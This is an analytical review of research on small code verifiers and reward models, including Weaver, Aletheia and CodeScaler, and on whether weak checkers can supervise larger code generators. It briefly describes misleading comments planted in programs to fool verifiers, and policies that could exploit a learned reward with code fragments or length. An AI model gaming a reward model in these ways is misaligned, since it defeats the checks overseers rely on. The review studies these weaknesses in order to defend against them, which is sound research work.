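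On hard problems, a fixed small ranker still helped a larger generator, but without a test, its score stayed below half of the full suite's at every generator size.

### The bugs that rankers miss

On average across the benchmarks, the programs that one test removed were 89th out of 128 in the larger ranker's order. A random order would have put them near the middle, so the ranker generally ranks wrong programs lower. But best-of-64 depends almost entirely on the first few places, and some wrong programs still rank that high.

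Orlanski and colleagues looked at programs that a ranker had placed in its top 16 but that failed the first test. Many differed from a correct solution by a tiny detail. One binary search computed its midpoint with `/` instead of `//`. In Python, `/` can give 5.5 where `//` gives 5, and the program crashes when it uses 5.5 as a list index. Another program used `int(x / y)` instead of `x // y`. The two agree for positive numbers, but `int(-3 / 2)` is −1 and `-3 // 2` is −2.

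Such a program has the right algorithm, structure and variable names, so it looks almost exactly like the correct programs the ranker saw in training. A reader has to notice one character in several hundred tokens and work out its effect. When the program runs, that effect appears in the output or as a crash.

Some of the paper's other examples are less convincing. It lists multiplying three large numbers before taking a remainder as an overflow bug, but Python's integers don't overflow. It also lists `while len(x) > 0`, which does the same as the recommended `while x` when `x` is an ordinary list. Programs with these features must have failed for some other reason, so parts of the catalogue describe features of the missed programs without explaining their errors.

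A wrong program printed elsewhere in the paper shows how much one test can reveal. The problem asks whether a string is a shorter string written exactly twice. The program checks whether the string is any block repeated a whole number of times, so it prints YES for "aaa", which is three copies of "a". To find the error by reading, a verifier has to realise that the number of copies could be three. Running the problem statement's own example exposes the error immediately, because it includes "aaa" with the answer NO. A single test in this problem can contain up to 100 strings, so one test can check the program on many inputs.

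Filtering therefore removes the kind of mistake that a reader finds hardest. It also made the results less dependent on the random training seed. With ten tests, the standard deviation of the larger ranker's score fell by 46%.

Many problems don't have even one real test, though a small model could write the missing tests, as in CodeRM (discussed later). The experiments also covered only one family of generators, Qwen 2.5 Coder, and programs that fit in a single Python file. The researchers suggest using filters to speed up reinforcement learning, but they didn't train a policy, and a good best-of-64 score doesn't guarantee useful training rewards. CodeScaler gives more direct evidence because it uses a small reward model in place of tests during training.

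### Combining many weak verifiers

Several small verifiers together might be reliable enough even when one isn't, provided they make different mistakes. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) built a system called Weaver on this idea in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*. The main difficulty is deciding how much weight to give each verifier. Averaging their scores gives the bad ones too much influence, while learning good weights normally takes thousands of labelled answers.

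Weaver estimates each verifier's accuracy mostly from how often it agrees with the others. It first turns every score into an accept or reject vote. Suppose a share $\pi$ of all answers are correct, and that the verifiers' mistakes are independent once we know whether an answer is correct. Using Youden's index, the covariance between the votes of verifiers $i$ and $j$ is then

$$\text{Cov}(S_i, S_j) = \pi(1 - \pi) J_i J_j$$

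Two good verifiers agree more than chance would predict because both are tracking the truth. With three verifiers, the three covariances are enough to find all three accuracies. If $\pi$ is 0.5 and the covariances are 0.12, 0.10 and 0.075, then the products $J_1J_2$, $J_1J_3$ and $J_2J_3$ are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives $J_1^2 = 0.64$, so $J_1$ is 0.8, and the others are 0.6 and 0.5. (Changing the sign of all three would fit equally well, so the method has to assume that most verifiers are better than chance.)

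In practice, Weaver fits all the pairs at once by gradient descent. Each verifier's overall acceptance rate then determines its TPR and FPR, and Weaver combines the votes using Bayes' rule. An acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by TPR/FPR, and a rejection multiplies them by (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR). Weaver needs labels for only about 1% of the questions, or five to ten of them, to estimate $\pi$, set the thresholds for votes and discard verifiers that accept or reject nearly everything.

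A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 100 answers per question, and 33 reward models and prompted judges scored them. Averaged over four benchmarks, the first answer was correct 68.4% of the time, the most common answer 72.2%, and Weaver's choice 87.7%. At least one of the 100 answers was correct for 91.9% of questions, which is the highest accuracy any selection method could reach. Choosing by the average score of ten reward models that ranked highly on a public leaderboard gave only 69.1%.

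Most of these verifiers were not small, with sizes up to 72 billion parameters. With an 8-billion-parameter generator and verifiers no larger than that, Weaver raised accuracy from 47.2% to 70.0%. This closed 45% of the gap to the 97.4% ceiling, compared with 82% in the larger setting.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a 400-million-parameter model to predict Weaver's combined scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy on the larger generator's answers, cut the computation for verification by 99.97%, and added less than 1% to the computation for generating the answers. The generator was about 175 times larger than this model, a far higher ratio than in any of the code ranking experiments. But the small model had trained on 80% of the questions in each benchmark and was tested only on the remaining 20%. When it trained on 5%, it scored 42.6% on the difficult science questions of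 GPQA Diamond, no better than taking the generator's first answer. The small model seems to have become a good verifier for one narrow kind of question, after the large verifiers had judged hundreds of examples.

One of the four benchmarks consists of maths problems with short final answers and the other three are multiple-choice tests, so none involves writing programs. The generator also usually answered the questions correctly, while correct programs are rare on CodeContests. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that Weaver had trouble on AIMO 2024, a set of competition maths problems, because correct answers were rare.

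The independence assumption is probably the bigger problem for code. If every verifier reads programs without running them, they may all miss the same `/` that should be `//`. Weaver would then treat their agreement as evidence that they are accurate and give the wrong program a high score. Adding a test that runs the program would help much more than adding another verifier that only reads it, because the test's mistakes have different causes.

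### Deferring to a stronger check

A weak verifier can also be used to decide which outputs need a stronger check. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study a rule with two thresholds in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*. The rule accepts outputs that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a stronger verifier.

Suppose that a full test run costs 1, accepting a wrong program costs $a$, and rejecting a correct one costs $b$. Suppose also that the weak verifier is calibrated, so that a program with score $w$ has probability $w$ of being correct. Accepting it then has an expected cost of $a(1 - w)$, and rejecting it costs $bw$. Choosing the cheapest action gives the thresholds

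$$t_{\text{low}} = \frac{1}{b} \qquad t_{\text{high}} = 1 - \frac{1}{a}$$

as long as the first is below the second. With $a = 10$ and $b = 5$, one should reject below 0.2, accept above 0.9 and run the tests in between.

Calibration alone isn't enough to make this useful. The scores also need to be close to 0 or 1 often, a property Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness. If 30% of programs are correct, a verifier that gives every program a score of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated, but the rule sends every program to the tests, for an average loss of 1. With a calibrated verifier that gives 28% of programs a score of 0.95 and the rest 0.05, the rule never uses the tests, and the expected loss falls to about 0.32, all of it from occasional mistakes.

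A ranker trained on pairs might have neither property, since its loss constrains only differences between scores for the same problem. Using one with this rule would first require comparing its scores with real test results. Kiyani and colleagues' practical algorithm makes such comparisons as it runs. It starts with rough thresholds and adjusts them whenever the strong verifier checks an output, aiming for chosen rates of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. It also sends a few confidently scored outputs to the strong verifier at random. Without these checks, the algorithm would never correct for a verifier that wrongly accepted everything. Its error guarantees don't require a calibrated verifier or a stable stream of problems, though they are loose until the algorithm has made enough checks.

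The savings in their experiments depended on how sharp the weak verifier's scores were. On small Sudoku puzzles, checking every move with the strong verifier solved 44.2% of puzzles with 5.32 checks per puzzle. The algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87 checks, and the weak verifier alone solved 33.6%. On the hardest maths problems, where the weak scores were less decisive, the algorithm reached 60% accuracy with two checks per problem, compared with 63.5% for 2.8 checks. The weak verifier was DeepSeek-Chat and the generator was GPT-4o-mini, so these results aren't evidence about small verifiers.

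That method was not tested on code, but *Confidence-Gated Transductive Test Generation for Code Reranking* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to writing tests. Its system works out expected outputs with a method that needs little computation, and uses a more demanding one only when its confidence is low. It ranked programs better than earlier methods and needed less computation than using the more demanding method on every input.

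For contest programs, running a test before the ranker, as in Orlanski and colleagues' experiments, makes more sense than scoring first, because one test runs faster than the ranker. Deferral would be more useful where even a single test is slow, as in large repositories. But its error targets need care when correct programs are rare, because accepting even a small share of the wrong programs can then let through more wrong programs than correct ones. Because the decision depends only on the score, the guarantees are also averages over all outputs, so a system could meet its target while accepting every program with a particular bug.

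## Aletheia: verifiers of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters tested on stronger models' code

The rankers in the previous section score a program without writing out any reasoning first, and they miss small errors whose effects appear only when the program runs. A verifier that reasons before answering could trace the program and catch some of these errors. *Aletheia* tests such verifiers, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, on programs written by generators with up to 70 billion. The experiments mostly measure how often a verifier picks the one correct program from a short list. The paper also claims that these verifiers can supervise much larger policies, which is harder to establish.

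### Building the lists

The researchers built their testbed in five steps.

1. They took problems from CodeContests+, a collection of programming contest problems with about 25 machine-made tests each. They kept a problem only if its tests accepted more than 90% of known correct submissions and rejected more than 90% of known wrong ones. They also dropped problems with fewer than five tests or a time limit above three seconds, which left 4,903.
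2. For each problem, they sampled 50 programs in Python, C++ and Java from a mix of four weaker and four stronger generators.
3. They ran every program and recorded the share of tests it passed.
4. They assembled lists of two to five programs by the same generator, exactly one of which passed every test. In an easy list, the wrong programs pass less than half of the tests. In a hard list, they pass 70% to 90%.
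5. They split the lists so that no problem appears in both training and testing. The verifiers trained on 50,000 easy lists from the weaker generators, which cover 1,247 problems.

The prompt contains the problem and the candidates, and states that exactly one candidate is completely correct. The verifier writes out its reasoning and then names its choice. Because a single generator wrote all the candidates, the verifier can't use the shortcut that Wen and colleagues' agents found, identifying which model wrote each program.

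There are four test sets. Apart from the first, each differs from the training data in one respect.

| Test set | Generators | Tests passed by wrong programs | Lists | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | Weaker | Under 50% | 3,000 | 456 |
| Stronger generators | Stronger | Under 50% | 3,000 | 151 |
| Harder comparisons | Weaker | 70% to 90% | 3,000 | 137 |
| Adversarial edits | Weaker | Under 50% | 18,000 | 456 |

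The adversarial set reuses the lists from the first set and adds misleading remarks to the programs without changing what they do. The researchers tried twelve edits and kept the six that most reliably pushed untrained models toward the wrong answer. Three make a wrong program look better by stating that it is correct, that it is the contest's reference solution, or that an experienced developer wrote it. The other three make the correct program look worse by pointing to an error that isn't there, stating that the code is incorrect, or attributing it to a junior developer.

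The generators' sizes matter for the claim about supervision, so the last three columns of this table give the size ratio between each stronger generator and each verifier.

| Generator family | Weaker | Stronger | Ratio to 1.5B verifier | Ratio to 7B verifier | Ratio to 14B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 6.7B | 33B | 22 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 27B | 18 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
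| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 70B | 47 | 10 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7B | 32B | 21 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The 14-billion-parameter verifier is larger than all the weaker generators, so for that verifier only the stronger-generator set involves supervising a larger model.

The largest verifier may well be better at contest programming than some of the generators it judges, even though it has fewer parameters. The verifiers start from models that were trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, to reason at length. The generators are ordinary instruction-following models from 2024 or earlier.

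### Reading the scores against chance

A random guess is right half the time on a list of two programs and a fifth of the time on a list of five. The test sets contain equal numbers of lists of each length, so the chance level is

$$c = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{5}\right) = 0.321$$

We can correct an accuracy $a$ for guessing by asking how far it gets from chance to perfection, which is $(a - c)/(1 - c)$. For lists of a fixed length $N$, this is the same thing as Youden's index. A verifier that always names a candidate and is right with probability $a$ has a TPR of $a$. It picks one of the $N - 1$ wrong programs with probability $1 - a$, so its FPR is $(1 - a)/(N - 1)$, and

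$$J = a - \frac{1 - a}{N - 1} = \frac{a - 1/N}{1 - 1/N}$$

The match is only approximate when lengths are mixed. The table gives accuracy for the full training recipe with the longest reasoning budget (16,000 tokens), followed by the corrected figure in brackets.

| Test set | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 14B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | 49.6% (26%) | 74.8% (63%) | 88.0% (82%) |
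| Stronger generators | 46.1% (21%) | 67.3% (52%) | 83.7% (76%) |
| Harder comparisons | 40.7% (13%) | 53.1% (31%) | 66.8% (51%) |
| Adversarial edits | 41.0% (13%) | 65.0% (49%) | 83.7% (76%) |

The 14-billion-parameter verifier does well on programs by the stronger generators, although it trained only on programs by weaker ones. But those generators are at most five times its size. The 1.5-billion-parameter verifier is the only one more than ten times smaller than the generators, and its score is only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect.

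The small drop from the first row to the second is encouraging, but we can't infer from it how well these verifiers would handle a stronger generator's typical mistakes, because both sets include only wrong programs that fail more than half of their tests. If stronger generators make subtler mistakes, as evidence discussed later suggests, this rule excludes many of them. The two sets also contain different problems, which could have made the drop larger or smaller.

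The verifiers do worse when mistakes are subtle. On the harder comparisons, the largest verifier's corrected score falls from 82% to 51%, and the 7-billion-parameter verifier's score halves. The programs in those comparisons came from the weaker generators. No test set combines stronger generators with hard comparisons, although that combination is probably closest to what a small verifier supervising a strong generator would face.

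Even the hard lists exclude incorrect programs that pass nearly every test. With 25 tests, a program that fails one has a pass rate of 96%, and one that fails two has a pass rate of 92%. Both are above the 90% limit, so none of the test sets contain such programs. The excluded programs include some with the kind of mistake that Orlanski and colleagues' rankers missed, such as rounding negative numbers the wrong way, when only one or two tests trigger it. However, a verifier that compares several similar programs can focus on the places where they differ, which should make small errors easier to find than in a program read alone.

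The paper's 95% confidence intervals extend about half a point to a point on each side, which is probably too narrow. The formula treats the 3,000 lists in a set as independent, but the stronger-generator and hard sets have only 151 and 137 problems, or about 20 lists per problem. A verifier that misunderstands one problem is likely to get many of the lists for that problem wrong.

The researchers repeated the main comparisons with Olmo 3, another 7-billion-parameter model. It averaged 76.1% across the four sets, compared with 65.0% for the original 7-billion-parameter verifier and 80.5% for the 14-billion-parameter one, so the choice of starting model can matter almost as much as doubling the size. Olmo 3 also lost more when the generators got stronger, falling 12 points, from 86.2% to 74.1%, while the original verifiers lost between 3 and 8.

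### Reasoning, fresh judgments and wrong judgments

The full recipe uses GRPO, but here it trains the verifier. For each list, the verifier writes 16 judgments. A judgment earns 1 if it names the correct program, 0 if it names a wrong one, and −1 if it breaks the answer format. The researchers made 781 updates with 64 lists each, a single pass through the training data. They then removed one part of the recipe at a time. These are average accuracies over the four test sets, where chance is 32.1%.

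| Training recipe | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 44.3% | 65.0% | 80.5% |
| Brief answers instead of long reasoning | 35.4% | 50.1% | 54.3% |
| A fixed set of judgments instead of fresh ones | 21.1% | 55.9% | 73.9% |
| Learning from correct judgments only | 32.3% | 52.7% | 67.2% |

**Long reasoning** helps larger verifiers more. Removing it lowers performance by 9 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 15 at 7 billion and 26 at 14 billion. Without it, going from 7 to 14 billion parameters adds only 4 points.

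Part of this gap may come from the starting models. The verifiers that answer briefly start from ordinary Qwen2.5 models, which hadn't learned from DeepSeek-R1. Comparing reasoning budgets avoids this problem because the starting model stays the same. With budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, the largest verifier scored 62.7%, 69.0% and 80.5%. The smallest scored 37.8%, 42.5% and 44.3%, so it gained much less from the larger budgets.

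**On-policy training** matters most for the smallest verifier. The researchers replaced it with direct preference optimization (DPO), training each verifier to prefer correct judgments to wrong ones from a set collected in advance from several models. The smallest verifier lost 23 points and fell well below chance, while the largest lost 7.

The smallest DPO verifier scored below chance because it failed to answer, not because it was systematically misled. It often kept writing without reaching a conclusion, so it gave a readable verdict only 43% of the time, and every unreadable answer counts as wrong. Dividing its accuracy by its response rate suggests that it was right about 49% of the time when it did answer, against 45% for the full recipe. It may have finished more often on easier lists, so this doesn't show that it judged better.

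The same calculation gives 44% for the smallest verifier trained on correct judgments alone, which answered 73% of the time. Fresh judgments and wrong judgments therefore seem mainly to have taught a verifier of this size to reach an answer. At 14 billion parameters, the verifiers trained with all three recipes answered at least 96% of the time, so the differences between them reflect the quality of their judgments.

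"On-policy" refers only to the verifier's own judgments. The programs it judges come from a fixed collection. If someone used the verifier to train a generator, the programs would also change as training went on, and none of these recipes updates the verifier on the new ones.

**Wrong judgments** are useful training data at all three sizes. When the researchers removed them using RAFT, a method that samples judgments from the current verifier and trains only on the correct ones, accuracy fell by 12 to 13 points. Training also became less stable for larger verifiers. The 14-billion-parameter verifier averaged 51.2% when trained on every correct judgment and 67.2% when trained on at most five per list. Easy lists produce many more correct judgments, so they dominate training without this limit.

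The researchers also measured how well each verifier could rank a whole list, and they conclude that wrong judgments become more important for ranking as verifiers grow. Their averages only partly support this, because the loss on their ranking measure rose from 7 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 12 at 7 billion, but was 11 at 14 billion.

Taking a majority vote over several sampled judgments didn't make up for leaving out part of the training method. For a 7-billion-parameter verifier trained with the full method and tested on pairs of programs, a majority vote over eight judgments raised accuracy from 80.0% to 83.0%.

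Adding stronger generators, harder comparisons and edited programs to the training data did not reliably improve the smallest verifier, which has 1.5 billion parameters. With this data, the reasoning verifier trained with the full method scored 41.5% on code from stronger generators, compared with 46.1% for the main version. Training recipes that need less compute mostly gained a point or less. This was one run at one model size, so it doesn't establish whether more varied training data helps in general.

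### What the training budget buys

In an earlier version of the paper, one update with the full recipe costs $7.81, $15.10 and $36.99 for the three sizes, or about $6,100, $11,800 and $28,900 over 781 updates. Training the largest verifier on correct judgments alone would cost about $10,100. According to the newest version, which prices an H200 GPU at $10.60 an hour, the full recipe costs 5.2 times as much as DPO at that size. DPO would then cost about $5,600 if the earlier totals still apply.

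Training a 14-billion-parameter verifier with DPO costs about as much as training a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier with the full recipe, and the larger verifier averages 73.9% instead of 44.3%. If only the training budget is limited, a larger verifier with a cheaper recipe is a much better choice. The reason to use a small verifier would be its lower running costs.

The DPO figure should be read with care because the researchers sampled 100 judgments for each of the 50,000 training lists, at least five million in total, while a full GRPO run generates only about 800,000. They describe this sampling as a one-time step, since later training runs can reuse the judgments, but anyone who needs just one verifier still has to generate them all.

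Here is what the extra money buys at 14 billion parameters.

| Test | DPO | Full recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | 82.6% | 88.0% |
| Stronger generators | 74.4% | 83.7% |
| Harder comparisons | 67.6% | 66.8% |
| Adversarial edits | 71.1% | 83.7% |

The full recipe makes the verifier more robust to unfamiliar generators and misleading remarks, but no better at telling a correct program from a nearly correct one. The two verifiers also scored about the same on Themis-CodeRewardBench, an outside benchmark for code reward models, with 85.8% for DPO and 85.3% for the full recipe. Stripping the comments from every program before the verifier reads it might provide some of the robustness to remarks without the full recipe.

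The cheapest option is to train the smallest verifier to answer briefly, which costs $0.59 per update, or less than $500 for the whole run. That verifier averages 35.4%, only 3 points above chance. For a low budget, the researchers suggest a 7-billion-parameter verifier that answers briefly, which averages 50.1%.

Long reasoning also makes a verifier use a lot of compute. Consider a verifier that judges five programs by a 32-billion-parameter generator, each 287 tokens long, the average in the stronger-generator set. If we estimate compute as parameters times tokens written, a 14-billion-parameter verifier that uses its whole 16,000-token budget needs about five times as much as the generator needed to write all five programs. A 1.5-billion-parameter verifier needs about half as much as the generator. Most judgments probably stop short of the limit, and these estimates leave out the compute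 used for reading, but the largest verifier could easily use more compute than the generator it supervises.

### From picking a program to supervising a policy

The first version of *Aletheia*, from January 2026, said that verifiers of this kind could reliably supervise much larger code generators. An early version also hypothesized that the training method produces robust verifiers able to "scalably supervise much larger policy models". The newest version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, has a more modest abstract that describes the work as a step toward wider use of verifiers in training. Yet its discussion of related work now says that the paper shows what the early version had hypothesized. The new version adds the ranking measure, outside benchmarks and a best-of-16 test, but the researchers still haven't trained a generator with any of their verifiers.

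The best-of-16 test used a generator with 7 billion parameters. A random choice among its 16 programs was correct for 15.6% of problems, and choosing with real tests raised this to 26.2%. The three verifiers trained with the full recipe reached 19.9%, 22.8% and 24.8%, in order of size. They recovered 41%, 68% and 87% of the improvement from real tests. Each score is uncertain by about 2.5 points either way, so these shares are rough.

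The verifier that recovered 87% of the improvement is twice the size of the generator. Its result is impressive for a method that runs no code, and much better than the accuracy on hard lists might suggest. The smallest verifier recovered less than half of the improvement. It is the only one in the test with fewer parameters than the generator, which is 4.7 times its size. On the code questions in RM-Bench, another benchmark of pairs, it scored 53.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

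Reinforcement learning would require more of the verifier than this. Each list is guaranteed to contain one correct program, while a policy's programs for a hard problem are often all wrong. If a policy solves a problem 2% of the time, all eight programs in a group would be wrong 85% of the time. With real tests, GRPO would make no update for such a group, but with a verifier that has to pick a winner, it would reinforce one of the wrong programs. Even if the verifier always picked a correct program when there was one, it would reward a wrong program in almost six groups for every group in which it rewarded a correct one.

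This might do little harm if the winners were random, since the updates would tend to cancel, and it could even help if the winner was usually the closest to a working solution. It would be much worse if the verifier consistently picked wrong programs that shared some feature. One could also train a verifier to answer "none of these" or to judge each program alone, but the accuracies above might not carry over to either task.

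The researchers' evidence about rewards comes from the ranking measure. The verifier compares every pair of programs in a list, and each program's score is the number of comparisons it wins. They then compute Kendall's τ between these scores and the share of tests passed. Without ties, τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The full recipe's averages of 0.19, 0.41 and 0.52 therefore correspond to about 60%, 71% and 76% of pairs in the right order. (Unfinished verdicts count as ties here, which is how the smallest DPO verifier got a respectable 0.13 despite answering less than half the time.)

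*Aletheia* presents τ as capturing the separation between scores that policies need in order to learn, citing Noam Razin's work. But τ depends only on the order of the scores, so a verifier with barely separated scores could still get a perfect τ. Counting each program's wins in pairwise comparisons spreads the rewards out, but a group of eight programs takes 28 comparisons, and the verifier has to reason through each one separately. A verifier also gets a higher τ for ranking wrong programs by how many tests they pass, which a policy trained on pass-or-fail tests never needs.

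The researchers give two reasons for relying on such proxies. First, the result of a training run depends not only on the reward but also on what the policy could already do and on the details of the optimization. They cite work in which certain models improved even with random rewards. Second, a fair test would need long runs, because early training may only make a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. They cite a study of large-scale reinforcement learning in which roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of every run were discarded. They also admit that their measures are imperfect, and that even the better kinds of selection accuracy only weakly predict best-of-N results.

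The first reason is a good argument against judging a verifier by a single training run, but a weaker one against a controlled comparison that trains the same policy on the same problems with real tests, with the verifier and with random rewards. The random rewards would show how much the policy improves without any information about correctness, and the real tests would show how much improvement was possible. Computing time is the more serious obstacle, because each comparison needs at least three long runs, and the run with the verifier is especially slow if the verifier reasons for thousands of tokens about every program.

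## CodeScaler: a small reward model used in place of tests during training

CodeScaler is a reward model that has been used to train a code generator, unlike the *Aletheia* verifiers. Zhu and colleagues ran GRPO with its scores in place of test results, then compared the resulting policies with ones trained on real tests. A 1.7-billion-parameter version achieved most of the improvement that tests did, for a policy almost five times its size. However, CodeScaler itself learned from real test results on the same problems, so this approach still depends on tests.

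### Making the reward model

CodeScaler's training data came from an ordinary GRPO run with real tests on the DeepCoder problems. The policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, generated eight programs per problem, and training lasted 250 updates. The researchers discarded the programs from the first 100 updates. From the rest, they paired programs that passed every test with programs for the same problem that failed at least one, which gave 52,574 pairs.

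CodeScaler's training data also included pairs in which the rejected program was written for a different problem. These made up about 30% of the data. A reward model trained only to compare attempts at the same problem doesn't have to learn to check that a program addresses the problem, so a policy might earn high scores with irrelevant programs. On a held-out set that included such mismatches, the added pairs raised the probability that a good program outscores a bad one from 91% to 99%. Raising their share to 50% brought no further improvement.

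The researchers used these pairs and a pairwise loss to fine-tune reward models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of general-purpose reward models. They then ran GRPO again from the untrained policy, this time with CodeScaler's scores as the reward.

This second run uses two safeguards. The first is a syntax check that extracts the program from the policy's response and gives a reward of zero if there is no valid program. Without this check, the policy could earn rewards for fragments or code that Python can't parse, because a learned scorer can't reliably reject them. The second safeguard, which the researchers call validity-preserving reward shaping, transforms the scores so that valid programs score above zero. At the start of training, 32% of the programs had negative raw scores, so without this change broken code would have scored higher than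 many valid attempts. The share of invalid programs fell from 30–37% early in training to about 7% for the 8-billion-parameter policy, and fragments almost disappeared.

They also kept GRPO's penalty for moving too far from the initial policy. Some recent work drops this term, but Zhu and colleagues found that it helps stabilise training against a reward model.

### How much of the gain from tests it recovers

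The researchers also tried the original 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and AceCodeRM in the same set-up. AceCodeRM is a 7-billion-parameter reward model that Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained specifically for code in *ACECODER*. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter policy's average score on four benchmarks: LiveCodeBench, CodeContests and CodeForces, which contain contest problems, and MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

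| Reward during training | Size ratio | Average score | Share of execution gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | – | 25.0 | 0% |
| Real tests | – | 37.0 | 100% |
| CodeScaler 8B | 1 | 38.6 | 113% |
| CodeScaler 4B | 2 | 37.2 | 102% |
| CodeScaler 1.7B | 4.7 | 35.4 | 87% |
| AceCodeRM 7B | 1.1 | 33.2 | 68% |
| Skywork 8B | 1 | 29.3 | 36% |

For the smallest CodeScaler, for example, the share is (35.4 − 25.0)/(37.0 − 25.0), or 87%.

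These figures seem to come from single training runs, and the CodeContests set has only 239 problems, so 102% is best read as "about the same as tests". The largest reward model's lead over tests averages 1.55 points. About half of that comes from CodeForces, where the policy trained with the reward model scored 19.6%, against 16.4% for the one trained with tests. The reward model had no lead on MBPP, the easiest benchmark.

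The researchers also trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with the 8-billion-parameter reward model. It scored 43.4, compared with 39.1 when trained with tests. This is the better evidence for supervising a larger model, because the policy was larger than both the reward model and the model whose programs supplied the training pairs. But the policy was only 1.75 times the size of the reward model, and the comparison may overstate the reward model's advantage. Increasing the policy from 8 to 14 billion parameters added only 2 points with tests and almost 5 with CodeScaler, so the run with tests may have gone badly.

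Every policy in these experiments was less than five times the size of its reward model. The smallest reward model also did worst of the three, so we can't assume that the 87% would hold for a policy 20 or 100 times the size of its reward model.

### How a reward model can beat the tests it learned from

Oddly, a model trained to imitate test results was a better reward than the tests. One possible reason is that when all eight programs in a group fail, the tests give them the same reward, which provides no signal for GRPO. The untrained policy solved 5.35% of the CodeForces problems. On problems that hard, at least 64% of groups would contain no correct program, and more if the policy's successes were concentrated on a few problems. CodeScaler gives the eight failures different scores, so the policy still gets an update. As with *Aletheia*, rewarding wrong programs could do harm, but the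 update would help if the higher-scoring programs were closer to working.

An experiment with looser labels fits this explanation. Zhu and colleagues trained a version of CodeScaler that counted any program passing more than 70% of the tests as correct. The policy trained with this version scored higher than the one trained with strict labels on two of the three contest benchmarks, CodeForces (21.4% against 19.6%) and CodeContests (35.0% against 33.9%), but almost 5 points lower on MBPP. They conclude that strict labels are better, which is true on average, but looser labels seem to have helped on those two benchmarks.

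The comparison also gives the reward model a head start. When the second run begins, CodeScaler has already been trained on tested programs from 250 updates, and a fair comparison might give the policy trained on tests that extra computation too. The Skywork models had also been trained on 26 million curated preference pairs before they were trained on any of these programs.

A reward can also work better than tests in training without judging correctness more accurately. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, static checks gave more stable training than test execution and were especially reliable on harder problems, even though they can find an undefined variable but can't determine whether an algorithm solves the problem. The study trained a diffusion model, which refines a whole program over several passes, so the result may not carry over to ordinary generators,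 which write code from left to right.

### The tests it still depends on

In the main comparison, the policy trains on the same DeepCoder problems that supplied CodeScaler's training pairs, so the reward model had already seen correct and incorrect solutions to many of them, written by the same model the policy starts from. This setting is very different from scoring programs for problems that never had tests.

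In a larger run, the researchers had GPT-4o write 20,000 new problems, added them to DeepCoder's 24,000, and trained the 8-billion-parameter policy on the mixture with CodeScaler. The average rose from 38.6 to 39.6. Zhu and colleagues describe the whole 14.6-point improvement over the untrained policy as needing no test cases, but only the last one-point gain clearly depends on problems without tests.

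The quality of the original tests also matters. The researchers trained another reward model on programs from KodCode, which has machine-generated tests, and used both reward models to train policies on a third collection, rStarCoder. The policy trained with the KodCode reward model did worse on all three benchmarks reported, by 0.7 points on LiveCodeBench, 2.6 on CodeContests and 4.4 on CodeForces. The two reward models learned from different problems, so worse labels may not be the only cause, but a reward model probably inherits some faults from the tests used to label its training data.

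CodeScaler saves time when choosing among finished programs. On CodeForces problems with eight programs each, it took 0.31 seconds per problem, compared with 3.20 seconds for a method that writes and runs eight tests. But about two thirds of the slower method's time went on writing the tests. If tests already exist, running them takes about 1.1 seconds, so CodeScaler is three or four times as fast rather than ten times.

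### How accurate is it?

On programs from a training run of Qwen3-8B-Base, CodeScaler scored a correct program above an incorrect one 87.9% of the time. Correct programs scored 10.94 on average and incorrect ones 3.77, a gap of 1.71 standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off would accept about 80% of correct programs and 20% of incorrect ones, for a Youden's index of 0.61. That makes CodeScaler a fairly noisy verifier, yet training with it matched or beat training with tests. The wide gap between the means suggests that it avoids the nearly equal scores that Razin and colleagues warned about.

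The 87.9% probably overstates how well the reward model judges programs. The programs came from the same policy and the same collection of problems as the training pairs, and pooling programs from different problems rewards the model for recognising which problems are hard. Within groups of eight programs, the top-scoring one was correct 79.8% of the time, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the others were correct.

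Some evidence comes from other generators. When CodeScaler chose among eight programs by DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B for each CodeContests problem, accuracy rose from 18.4% to 25.1%. With Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 15.9% to 21.8%. In each case, AceCodeRM's choices solved only three or four fewer problems out of 239. Both generators are smaller than CodeScaler's own 14-billion-parameter policy.

Among the programs that scored highest in their group, the wrong ones were on average 28% longer than the correct ones. Among those that scored lowest, responses with correct programs were about half as long as responses with wrong ones. The researchers interpret this as a bias toward length in the reward model. But these averages compare different problems, and harder problems need longer programs and produce more failures, so difficulty alone could explain some of the pattern.

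One example does compare two programs for the same problem, which is to count the swaps of neighbouring balls needed to move all the black balls to the right. A short, correct program scored 3.97. A wrong program that moves the black balls to the left scored 7.53, and it is more than twice as long and full of comments. For one black ball followed by two white ones, the answer is 2 but the wrong program prints 0, so a small test would have caught the error.

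A bias like this could lead to over-optimization, so the researchers extended one run from 250 to 650 updates. Both the reward score and the share of problems solved kept rising, which is reassuring for a policy and reward model of similar size. A long run with the 1.7-billion-parameter reward model would be more informative, because Gao and colleagues found that small reward models fail sooner under optimization.

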